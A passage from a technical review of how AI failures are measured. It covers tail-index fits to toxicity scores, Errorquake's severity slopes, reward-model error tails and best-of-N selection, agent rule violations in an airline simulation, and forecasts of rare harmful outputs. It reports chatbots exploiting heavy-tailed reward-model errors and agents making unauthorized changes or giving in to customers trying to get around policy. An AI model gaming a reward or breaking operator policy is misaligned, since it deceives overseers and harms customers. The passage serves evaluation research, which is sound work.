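Zhou's pilot compared Qwen with and without random noise added to its inputs, using 2,000 prompts per condition. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. Both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test comfortably. But each fit used only 100 exceedances, and the formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference at that sample size. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

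The full runs appeared to show extremely heavy tails in all four models, with ξ ranging from 0.91 to 1.21 when the threshold was set at the 95% quantile. A ξ of 1.21 would imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The GPD also failed the goodness-of-fit test for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99% quantile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01.

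Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99% quantile, 14% were also above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Detoxify gave almost the same score, between 0.995 and 0.998, to a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers. Zhou therefore converted every score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum, and fitted the tails again.

| Model | ξ, original scores (95% quantile) | ξ, logits (99% quantile) |
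|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

All four logit fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the small samples weaken this evidence. A threshold at the 99% quantile leaves about 300 scores per model, fewer than the study's minimum of 500.

The last false positive appeared when Zhou compared the logits at five thresholds, from the 95% to the 99% quantile. At the 97% quantile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates. Their estimates differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair met these conditions at any other threshold. The result failed the fifth gate because Qwen's estimate varied with the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across a wider scan. If an evaluator had reported only the 97% quantile, the finding would have appeared sound.

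### What the logit result shows

Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed estimates to the scores near 1. Those scores explain the estimate of −1.01 well, but they can hardly explain the estimates around +1, because a pile-up at the maximum shortens a tail. The more likely reason for the estimates around +1 is that most scores were tiny, with an average near 0.003. The logit of a small score is almost the same as its logarithm, so if the logits have an exponential tail, the original scores follow a power law until they get close to 1, much like the losses of the bank that cannot lose more than $10 billion.

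The logit transform also changes what ξ measures. An estimate of −1.01 means roughly that, near the top of the scale, halving the distance to 1 halves the share of outputs that score higher.

| Scale | ξ | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Score, s | −1 | Has an upper limit |
| Logit, ln(s/(1 − s)) | 0 | Exponential |
| Odds, s/(1 − s) | 1 | Power law with an infinite mean |

All three scales rank the outputs in the same order. The near-zero estimates show that the logits have light tails, but the tail of the harm depends on how harm grows with the score. A Detoxify score is an estimated probability that a text is toxic and isn't meant to measure harm, so a score of 0.998 indicates more confidence than 0.9, but not necessarily more toxicity.

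The choice of scale could hide a real difference between models. If two models' logits both have exponential tails but one tail decays more slowly, ξ is zero for both on the logit scale but differs between them on the odds scale.

### The verdict and its limits

Zhou concluded that ξ did not distinguish the models beyond what the mean and TVaR already showed, because none of the six pairs met all the conditions. But five of the pairs were not comparable, because their means or TVaRs either differed too much or could not be shown to be close enough. The conclusion therefore depends on one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, whose estimates of ξ differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals.

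The estimated difference is just under the cutoff of 0.10. The rule misses more than half of real differences of about that size, even with 1,500 exceedances. With about 300 exceedances, the difference has a standard error of roughly 0.08 and a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.25. These data can't exclude a difference of 0.2, which would be large enough to matter for extrapolation.

Zhou also departed from the original plan, which named the 95% quantile of the original scores as the main result. Zhou switched to logits and the 99% quantile after the problems had appeared, but discloses this and points out that no pair passed at any of the five thresholds. At the 99% quantile, though, the stability gate works in only one direction because there is no threshold two points higher.

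Zhou also scored the same completions by how improbable each was under Qwen, a score without a maximum. The GPD was rejected on this score too, failing the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds tried. Zhou's examples from the top of this scale include website code and a stray end marker, so the tail seems to mix different kinds of text, which no transform can fix. Zhou has not yet shown that a genuine difference in real data would pass the five gates, though the pass criteria worked on simulated data.

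### Tails of reward-model error

Researchers first paid close attention to tail shape in language models because of *reward models*, which learn to predict human ratings of answers. Developers train chatbots to maximize the predicted ratings. Because the predictions contain errors, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. The penalty is based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

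*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this KL penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot gives answers with a reward above t in a fraction 1/t of cases. This raises its average reward by about 1 or more, however large t is. If rewards originally followed a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, the KL divergence is about 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.002 for t = 10,000. The chatbot can therefore gain the same reward with almost no penalty by exploiting ever rarer and larger errors, without becoming any more useful. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the divergence stays close to 1 at both values of t, so the penalty works.

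Kwa and colleagues then measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts. The larger model, Starling 7B, gave chatbot answers rewards that looked approximately normal. On random strings of text, the evidence was ambiguous, with one outlier on the exponential quantile plot and a Hill estimate of about 0.20. That estimate does not indicate a heavy tail, because system A's exponential losses, which are light-tailed, give 0.18 at the 99% quantile. A search for high-reward texts also found nothing extreme. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

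Their guarantee for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of an answer's true quality. They doubted this holds in practice, because other researchers had found that training too hard on a reward model makes answers worse. Later theory summarized in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the error's tail with the tail of true quality. The heavier the error's tail is by comparison, the less optimization helps, and if it is heavy enough, optimization does harm.

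Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which preserves the order of the answers. They then trained a small chatbot on these rewards and checked its progress with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. They were much steadier with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in the probability of individual answers more severely. The scale of the rewards mattered because training responds to their size as well as their order.

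Rescaling scores has no effect when a system uses only their order, as in *best-of-N* selection, where a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adapt the selection to a Hill estimate for each prompt and report tails ranging from light to heavy. They call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum of 1. This is a looser use of the term, because such a tail has an upper limit. They warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

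In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that true quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. They show that as N grows, the selected answers keep improving if errors are normally distributed, level off if errors are exponential-type, and return to the quality of a random answer if errors are heavy-tailed. A heavy tail can be too mild to notice. In a simulation with a power-law tail of α = 30, quality was still rising at 512 answers. In tests on public sets of real answers, tail failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

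Selection can go wrong without heavy tails, so a light-tailed reward model is not necessarily safe. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider the case where the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. By their formula, the highest-scoring incorrect answer matches the score of the highest-scoring correct one at around 260 answers, and adding more answers then favors the incorrect ones. Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for errors that vary most among bad answers.

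### A checklist for evaluators

1. Decide which scale matters and why. Use money if the result will set a price. If a decision depends only on the order of the outputs, compare ranks or quantiles instead of estimating ξ.
2. Choose the smallest difference in ξ that would change a decision, and calculate the number of exceedances needed. Under a rule like Zhou's, set the cutoff at about two thirds of that difference, and calculate the sample size from the cutoff.
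3. Write down the thresholds, tests and pass criteria before scoring the main sample.
4. Check how many scores lie near the maximum or are tied, and read the highest-scoring outputs. If they are different kinds of failure, analyze each kind separately.
5. Plot the exceedances and the mean excess. Then plot ξ with its confidence interval over the whole range of thresholds.
6. Test the fit by simulation, fitting each simulated data set afresh. Compare it with a lognormal and a stretched exponential. If the comparison is undecided, extrapolate with each distribution and report the range.
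7. After any transform, repeat the checks on the new scale, including the minimum number of exceedances, and report ξ on both scales.
8. Before crediting a difference between models to tail shape, show that their means and TVaRs are equivalent. Report all three statistics, and if no difference in ξ appears, give the largest one that the data could have missed.

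## Whether models with equal error rates fail equally badly

Systems A and B had equal error rates and very different worst cases, but both were hypothetical. Among real models, Zhou found no pair with matching means and TVaRs but different tail indices. *ERRORQUAKE* addresses the broader question of whether models with similar error rates make errors of similar severity, and Wang concludes that they don't. This is probably right, but a plain count of severe errors supports it better than Wang's fitted slopes, which are weak evidence.

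### How Errorquake grades errors

Wang had a language model write 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and history, at five levels of difficulty. Twenty-one models with downloadable weights answered them. Two language models, drawn in rotation from a pool of 22, compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. No model graded its own answers. The final score was the average of the two grades, or the median of three if the first two differed by more than a point.

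| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 0.5 | Trivial imprecision | A date off by one where it doesn't matter |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Major error | The wrong law cited in answer to a legal question |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented court case presented as fact |

A score of 3.5 means that only part of the answer is fabricated. Any score above zero counts as an error, so trivial slips raise the error rate, which ranged from 50% to 66%. Three people graded 519 of the answers, about 35 for each of 15 models, to check the judges.

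### The main result

Wang summarizes each model's errors by the severity slope, b, which is larger when errors become rarer more quickly as the score rises. The estimate comes from a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

b = 0.434 / (average score − cutoff + 0.25).

The average covers only errors that score at or above the cutoff. The 0.434 is 1/ln 10, and the 0.25 is half a step on the scale. If most errors lie just above the cutoff, the denominator is small and b is large.

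Wang treated two models' error rates as matched if they differed by less than 0.05, and their slopes as different if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had matched error rates but different slopes on what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and 31 did on the model judges' scores. The error rates Wang lists for the model judges' scores give 119 matched pairs, so about a quarter of those pairs had different slopes.

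Wang also constructs two distributions with the same error rate and different slopes, which proves that the error rate does not determine the slope. Only data can show whether real models with the same error rate differ in slope.

The formula assumes that errors become less frequent at a constant rate as scores rise, as in an exponential distribution. But an exponential fit best for only four of the 21 models. A stretched exponential fit best for 13, and a power law with a cut-off tail fit best for the other four. Wang's title uses "heavy-tailed" loosely, because no score can exceed 4.

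### Slopes measured from different cutoffs

Wang measured each model's slope from its own cutoff, which the software chose so that the fitted curve came as close as possible to the data. On the full set of questions, the cutoff was 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B, 2.0 for three models, 2.5 for ten (including Ministral-14B) and 3.0 for six.

The choice affects b because the formula assumes a scale without an upper end. Suppose that a model makes equally many errors at every level from 0.5 to 4. Its errors do not become rarer at all as severity rises, but the estimate of b still grows with the cutoff:

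| Cutoff | Average score at or above it | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| 3.0 | 3.50 | 0.58 |

When the cutoff is near the top of the scale, no error can lie far above it, so the slope looks steep. The effect is smaller when severe errors are rare. If errors become ten times rarer with each point on the scale, the formula gives a slope of 0.90 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 1.00 with a cutoff of 3.

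A bigger problem in Wang's data is that the slope, b, changes along the scale. On the first 4,000 questions, Ministral-14B's b was 0.53 with a cutoff of 0.5, 0.80 with a cutoff of 1.5, and 1.12 with a cutoff of 2.5. Seed-OSS-36B's b was 0.57 on those questions and 0.90 on all 10,000, mainly because the software moved its cutoff from 0.5 to 2.5.

Only three of the 31 separated pairs have the same cutoff. Nineteen of the 31 include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the two models measured from a cutoff of 0.5. One of those 19 is DeepSeek-V3.2 and its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1. When Wang compared these two from a shared cutoff, their slopes differed by 0.006, which is not significant (p = 0.87).

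Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have the same error rate, 0.586, and slopes that differ by 0.47. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smaller slope, so its errors should more often be severe. Wang's counts for the first 4,000 questions, scaled up to a million, do not support this prediction.

| Errors per million questions scoring at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
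| 1.5 | 150,000 | 208,000 |
| 2.0 | 69,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 11,000 | 18,300 |
| 3.0 | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 3.5 | 500 | 750 |

Each model made 17 errors that scored 3 or more. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both, the slopes are 0.93 and 1.12, and their difference of 0.19 is about as large as its standard error.

Using the same cutoff for every model does not remove all the differences, though. Wang found 22 separated pairs with a cutoff of 1.5, 38 with 2.0 and 27 with 2.5. If all the slopes were equal, sampling error alone would separate at most about one pair. Only two pairs remained separated with a cutoff of 3.0, but few errors are left at that cutoff, and they can take only three values.

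The number of separated pairs also depends on how the judges' grades are combined. On the first 4,000 questions, it was 30 with the usual rule, 7 with the first judge's grades alone, and 58 with the lower of the two grades. The ranking of models by b is also sensitive to the scale. Merging the nine levels into seven gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.43 with the original, and merging them into five lowered the correlation further. In a pilot study, the human rater reliably told apart only six of the nine levels, so the ranking relies on finer distinctions than that rater could make.

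### The unexplained human scores

The paper's headline figure of 85 pairs comes from 186,521 human-consensus scores, but the human study Wang describes covers 519 answers. If three people graded all 186,521 and each spent one minute per answer, they would need more than 9,000 hours in total. Wang cites an appendix for these scores, but it contains a comparison of results from model judges and no explanation of who graded the answers or how.

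Wang gives DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B as an example of the human-consensus result, but their error rate and difference in slopes are the same as in the model judges' results for the first 4,000 questions. This could be a slip in the text, but it adds to the doubt about where the 85 comes from. Wang writes that the human-validation data are public, but the paper's Zenodo record, dated June 2026, contains only the PDF. Since it includes neither the scores nor an account of how people produced them, the 31 pairs from model judges are the better-documented result, though they have the problems described above.

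### Counting severe errors directly

Two models can also be compared without a slope, by counting the errors each makes at or above the same severity threshold. Wang did this for the pairs with matched error rates. After correction for multiple comparisons, the models in 58 pairs differed significantly in how often they made errors scoring 3 or more, and those in 76 pairs differed at 2.5 or more. These tests assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. They also compare models on something a buyer is likely to want to know, which is how many bad errors to expect.

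Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates on the first 4,000 questions, 0.607 and 0.592, but Llama made 39 errors that scored 3 or more and Qwen made 13. For any one pair of equally good models, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

Some wider gaps are doubtful. On all 10,000 questions, Gemma-3-4B made 371 severe errors (scoring 3 or more) and Mistral-Small-24B made 41, with overall error rates of 0.558 and 0.564. But Gemma made 243 of its severe errors on the first 4,000 questions, where its error rate was only 0.387, which implies a rate of about 0.67 on the rest. Mistral-Small's error rate hardly changed across the same questions, so the grading of Gemma's answers most likely changed between the two batches.

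Other small models show a similar jump, possibly because of missing grades. Wang reports that in the first batch, the second judge often failed to return a grade, especially for small models. Phi-3.5-mini had grades from both judges on only 95 of 4,000 answers. When only one judge grades an answer, that judge alone can give it a 3, whereas an average of two usually reaches 3 only if both judges are harsh. Up to 23 of the 58 pairs could involve Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B, which both show the jump.

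The judges also give too many high scores. In a pilot with 100 answers, an expert gave two of them a severe score, meaning 3 or more. The judges gave severe scores to the same two and to seven others, so the true number of severe errors could be several times smaller than Wang's counts. This would not affect a comparison between models if the judges were equally harsh on all of them. In an audit of answers that the judges had scored 2.0, the share of scores that were too high ranged from 15% to 55% across 17 models. With only 20 answers per model, chance alone would give roughly that range, so the audit doesn't show whether the judges are biased against particular models.

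Individual judges can be very harsh. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that evaluate translations, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 6.12 major errors per passage, about six times as many as human experts did. Only 15% of the major errors it marked matched one that the experts had also rated as major. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also among the judges that graded the most answers in Errorquake. Rotating the judges spreads a harsh judge's effect across the other models, but not to the judge itself, which never grades its own answers.

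### Model size and fabrication

Wang also reports that larger models have a higher share of severe errors. This result covers the 14 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text they process. The rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 on the model judges' scores and −0.86 on human ratings. Wang reports a p-value of 0.006 for the first correlation, but with 14 models a correlation of −0.56 has a p-value of about 0.04. A p-value of 0.006 fits the correlation of −0.69 from the first 4,000 questions.

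When Wang used a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation changed sign, to +0.84. Wang interprets both results as real, with errors thinning out faster in the middle of the scale and more slowly at the top as models grow. A simpler explanation for at least part of the negative correlation is that the cutoffs differed between models. Five of the six smallest dense models have a cutoff of 3.0, compared with one of the eight larger ones, and a higher cutoff tends to give a larger b. Gemma-2-27B, which has the smallest slope of the 14, has a cutoff of 0.5, so its slope describes all of its errors and not just those at the top of the scale. The negative correlation also shrinks to −0.20 after adjusting for error rate.

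The human raters sorted the errors in the 519-answer study by cause, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83). Retrieval errors, where the model recalls the wrong fact, made up 71% of errors scoring from 0.5 to 1 and 14% of those scoring from 2 to 4. Between the same two ranges, fabrications rose from none to 39% of errors. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind, not just in degree.

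Part of this pattern follows from the scale's definitions, which reserve 3.5 and 4 for fabrications. A rater who follows them can't give an invented court case a 1. An invented book title that no reader would act on still gets a high score, while a wrong drug dose recalled from memory may get a lower one. Testing whether fabrications do more harm would require grading severity by consequences, without reference to the cause. If the finding holds, a company could still reduce its worst factual errors most by verifying that the cases, statutes and books a model cites exist.

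### A forecast that failed

A severity slope would be most useful if it could predict severe errors that a test is too small to contain. Wang tested this by using errors on the easier questions to forecast the number of severe errors on the harder ones. Before the test, Wang set a target of 0.75 for the rank correlation between forecast and actual counts. The correlation was 0.44 for errors scoring 3 or more and 0.64 for errors scoring 2.5 or more, a threshold that was not part of the original plan.

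The forecasts were also too low. For 17 of the 21 models, the actual number of errors scoring 3 or more was over 1.5 times the forecast, and no forecast was too high by that factor. An insurer who used these forecasts to set prices would have undercharged for most of the models.

The average difference between the slopes on easy and hard questions was only 0.04, but its standard deviation across models was 0.22. An error of that size in b changes a forecast made two points further up the scale by a factor of about 2.7. That explains some of the scatter in the forecasts, but not why so many were too low, because the slopes were too high about as often as they were too low. Wang accepts that b summarizes a distribution and is not a calibrated tool for extrapolation.

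### Violation rate and severity for agents

Rabanser and colleagues separate frequency from severity more simply in their agent tests, without fitting a curve. *Compliance* is the share of tasks on which an agent breaks no rule. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks with a violation. Each of these tasks gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25, 0.5 or 1), and the published score is one minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder violations.

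The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of the two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. A model judge checked the full record of each run for four kinds of violation: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get around the airline's policies. The newest models broke the rules least often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and high-severity violations were rare.

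The two measures reveal the difference between the two agents that earlier had the same combined safety score:

| | Agent with minor violations | Agent with catastrophic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 4% | 1% |
| Weight of each violation | 0.25 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Combined safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The combined scores are equal because a catastrophic violation has four times the weight of a minor one. If the minor violation is a $20 refund error and the catastrophic one is a $20,000 loss, the second agent's violations cost 250 times as much per task.

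Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. They recommend treating any decline in the safety measures as a hard constraint, so that a gain in consistency can't offset it. This is sound advice for a deployment decision, and it avoids the question of how many minor violations equal a catastrophe.

However, the test is too small to measure the severity of rare violations. After excluding tasks with known grading errors, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the remaining 26 τ-bench tasks five times. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs would have about a 27% chance of causing none in all 130. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of runs would produce only about five violations to estimate severity from. Repeated runs of the same task are also likely to fail in the same way, so 130 runs of 26 tasks provide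 less information than 130 separate tasks would.

### Ranking models by their worst outputs

Nitsure and colleagues had earlier proposed ranking models by TVaR. If two models each fail on 2% of queries and every other answer does no harm, the TVaR for the worst 2% of queries is the mean severity of their failures. TVaR can therefore be used to compare how badly models with equal error rates fail, without a slope, a tail index or a cutoff that varies by model.

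A ranking by TVaR normally depends on the chosen fraction of worst cases. Nitsure and colleagues avoided choosing one by using *second-order stochastic dominance*. One model dominates another if its TVaR is at least as good for every fraction, from the very worst outputs up to the overall mean. Anyone who dislikes risk, whether slightly or strongly, would then prefer it. In practice, each of two models often has the better TVaR at some fractions, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how far each model falls short of dominating the others and ranked the models by their average shortfall.

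They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of answer quality. The usual benchmark average, the mean win rate, measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. A model that narrowly wins on most queries and fails very badly on the rest can rank well. This explains why Flan-T5 ranked so much better by win rate than by TVaR.

On toxicity, accounting for the tail made less difference. Nitsure and colleagues collected about 200,000 completions from each of five models and ranked the models by TVaR and by quantiles. The two rankings were the same, with MPT-30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. Scoring the prompt along with the completion changed the order more than the choice of risk measure did.

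They convert each quality measure to a rank among all the models' outputs before computing TVaR, so their TVaR does not measure the size of a disaster. The worst output gets the same rank whether it is slightly worse than the next worst or a thousand times worse. The method can show that a model produces more than its share of the worst outputs. It therefore suits severity scores that only rank failures, but an insurer would need the same calculation in dollars.

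### Frontier models in late 2026

Errorquake covers no proprietary models, and Rabanser and colleagues' newest models date from mid-2026. Medical benchmarks provide some evidence about later models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models recognize which patients need urgent attention. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 68.5 and 71.1, too close to distinguish from Opus 5.5. Llama 3.1 8B came last of the 20 models with −116.6, below the score for escalating every patient.

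To account for severity, Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* assigns a fixed penalty of 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for either escalating a harmless case or escalating a serious one for the wrong serious reason. Suppose two models each make five errors on the same 100 cases. If one misses five serious cases and the other escalates five harmless ones, their penalties are 35 and 5 points. Models with equal error rates can therefore have a sevenfold difference in penalties, although the designers chose that factor and did not derive it from patient outcomes. All missed serious cases receive the same penalty, so the score can't be used to tell whether one model misses the deadliest conditions more often.

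Of the 190 pairs of models, 140 had scores that differed by more than the sampling error. The number fell to 86 when Cortico also allowed for the choice of medical conditions in the test. Neither figure includes a correction for the number of comparisons. The drop shows that even with 900 cases, a severity comparison can depend a lot on which kinds of case the test includes.

Wu and colleagues had similar difficulty telling the best systems apart. Four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

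## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs

Safety teams worry about outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, that are far rarer than the violations in Rabanser and colleagues' airline runs. Even a large test will probably contain no such outputs, but several recent methods try to estimate how likely they are.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose that a model answers n independent test queries without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

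p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.)

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the one-sided bound with a correction for comparing several candidates. An evaluator who tests 20 versions of a model and reports the one with the fewest failures needs the same correction, which doubles the bound to about 6/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which gives about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

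| Clean test queries | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day it allows at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A billion queries a day is a realistic volume. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone.

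Even one catastrophic failure a day is far too many. If a model receives a billion queries a day, its developer would need about 110 trillion test queries without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of even one failure in a year is below 1%. That many queries is equivalent to about 300 years of use.

The bound also assumes the test queries are independent draws from the queries users will send. If an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the test has 10,000 answers but only 100 prompts. A model that always fails on 3% of prompts would have about a 5% chance of passing, so the bound on the share of such prompts is 3 in 100 rather than 3 in 10,000.

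Measuring a failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes 10 million samples to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate.

### Two tails that are easy to confuse

Earlier sections dealt mainly with the tail of harm across failures, such as the probability that a failure causes a loss above $1 million. Research on rare outputs mostly concerns the tail of a behavior's probability across queries. Researchers choose the behavior in advance and treat every instance of it as equally bad. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single sampled response to a given query shows the behavior. It may be practically zero for most queries and close to 1 for a few.

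Suppose that one in 10,000 queries elicits the behavior from model E with a probability of 1 in 2, and that the rest never do. Every query elicits it from model F with a probability of 1 in 20,000.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a billion independent queries | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that a test of 1,000 queries, with 100 answers each, finds no failure | 90% | 0.7% |
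| Success rate for someone who knows the worst query | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

The two models have the same failure rate, but a test is much more likely to miss the problem in model E, and anyone who finds the right query can exploit that problem at will. Neither row of probabilities measures harm. Both models may cause no loss if the behavior is a mild insult, but even one failure may be unacceptable if the behavior is a weapon design.

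### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, uses a small set of test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). A probability cannot exceed 1, but this score has no upper limit.
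3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Plot the logarithms of these frequencies against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a frequency of one in n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line for 1,000 test queries gives the first two rows of this table. Extending the line gives the last three.

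| Frequency of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3.32 | 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.24 | 3% |
| 1 in a million | −0.55 | 18% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability. The worst of 1,000 test queries would almost never produce the behavior, even in thousands of attempts, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that produces it about once in 30 attempts.

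The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the first row had been 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹², the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.2% instead of 3%.

The line is straight only if the scores have a tail index of zero, which puts their maxima in the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls during training, which makes it worth trying but doesn't prove it. Ten scores are too few to test it well, because their estimated tail index would have a standard error of about 0.3 by the formula for a generalized Pareto fit.

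### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics of chemical and biological misuse and had a model generate as many as 100,000 queries on each. For each of four Claude models from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a lognormal distribution to −ln p.

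| | Straight line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | about 50 | about 240 |
| Forecasts below the actual maximum | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time. More test queries improved these forecasts but hardly improved the baseline. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the two methods were about equally accurate.

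Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security. The right benchmark for their method is a 63% rate of underestimates, higher than the 50% they give for an unbiased method, because it forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n queries is above that level 63% of the time. An underestimate rate of 34% therefore means that the forecasts tended to be too high, which is the safer error.

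The method did better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability, such as 50%, when no query in the test had done so. Developers need this kind of forecast after a test finds no failures. The method's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate from the model without sampling answers. A model can phrase the same information in many other ways, so the probability of the sentence is usually much lower than the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

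Deployments in the main test were at most 900 times as large as the evaluation sets. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended that far, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### Importance sampling

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and estimating a tiny one by sampling answers is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by sampling from an altered model that produces the behavior more often, then correcting for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is

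(1/k) × (h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) × p(x_k)/q(x_k)).

Each answer is weighted by p/q, so an answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 1,000 ordinary samples has a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers. An altered model that gives the same harmful answers half the time would produce about 500 in 1,000 samples, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million samples to be as precise.

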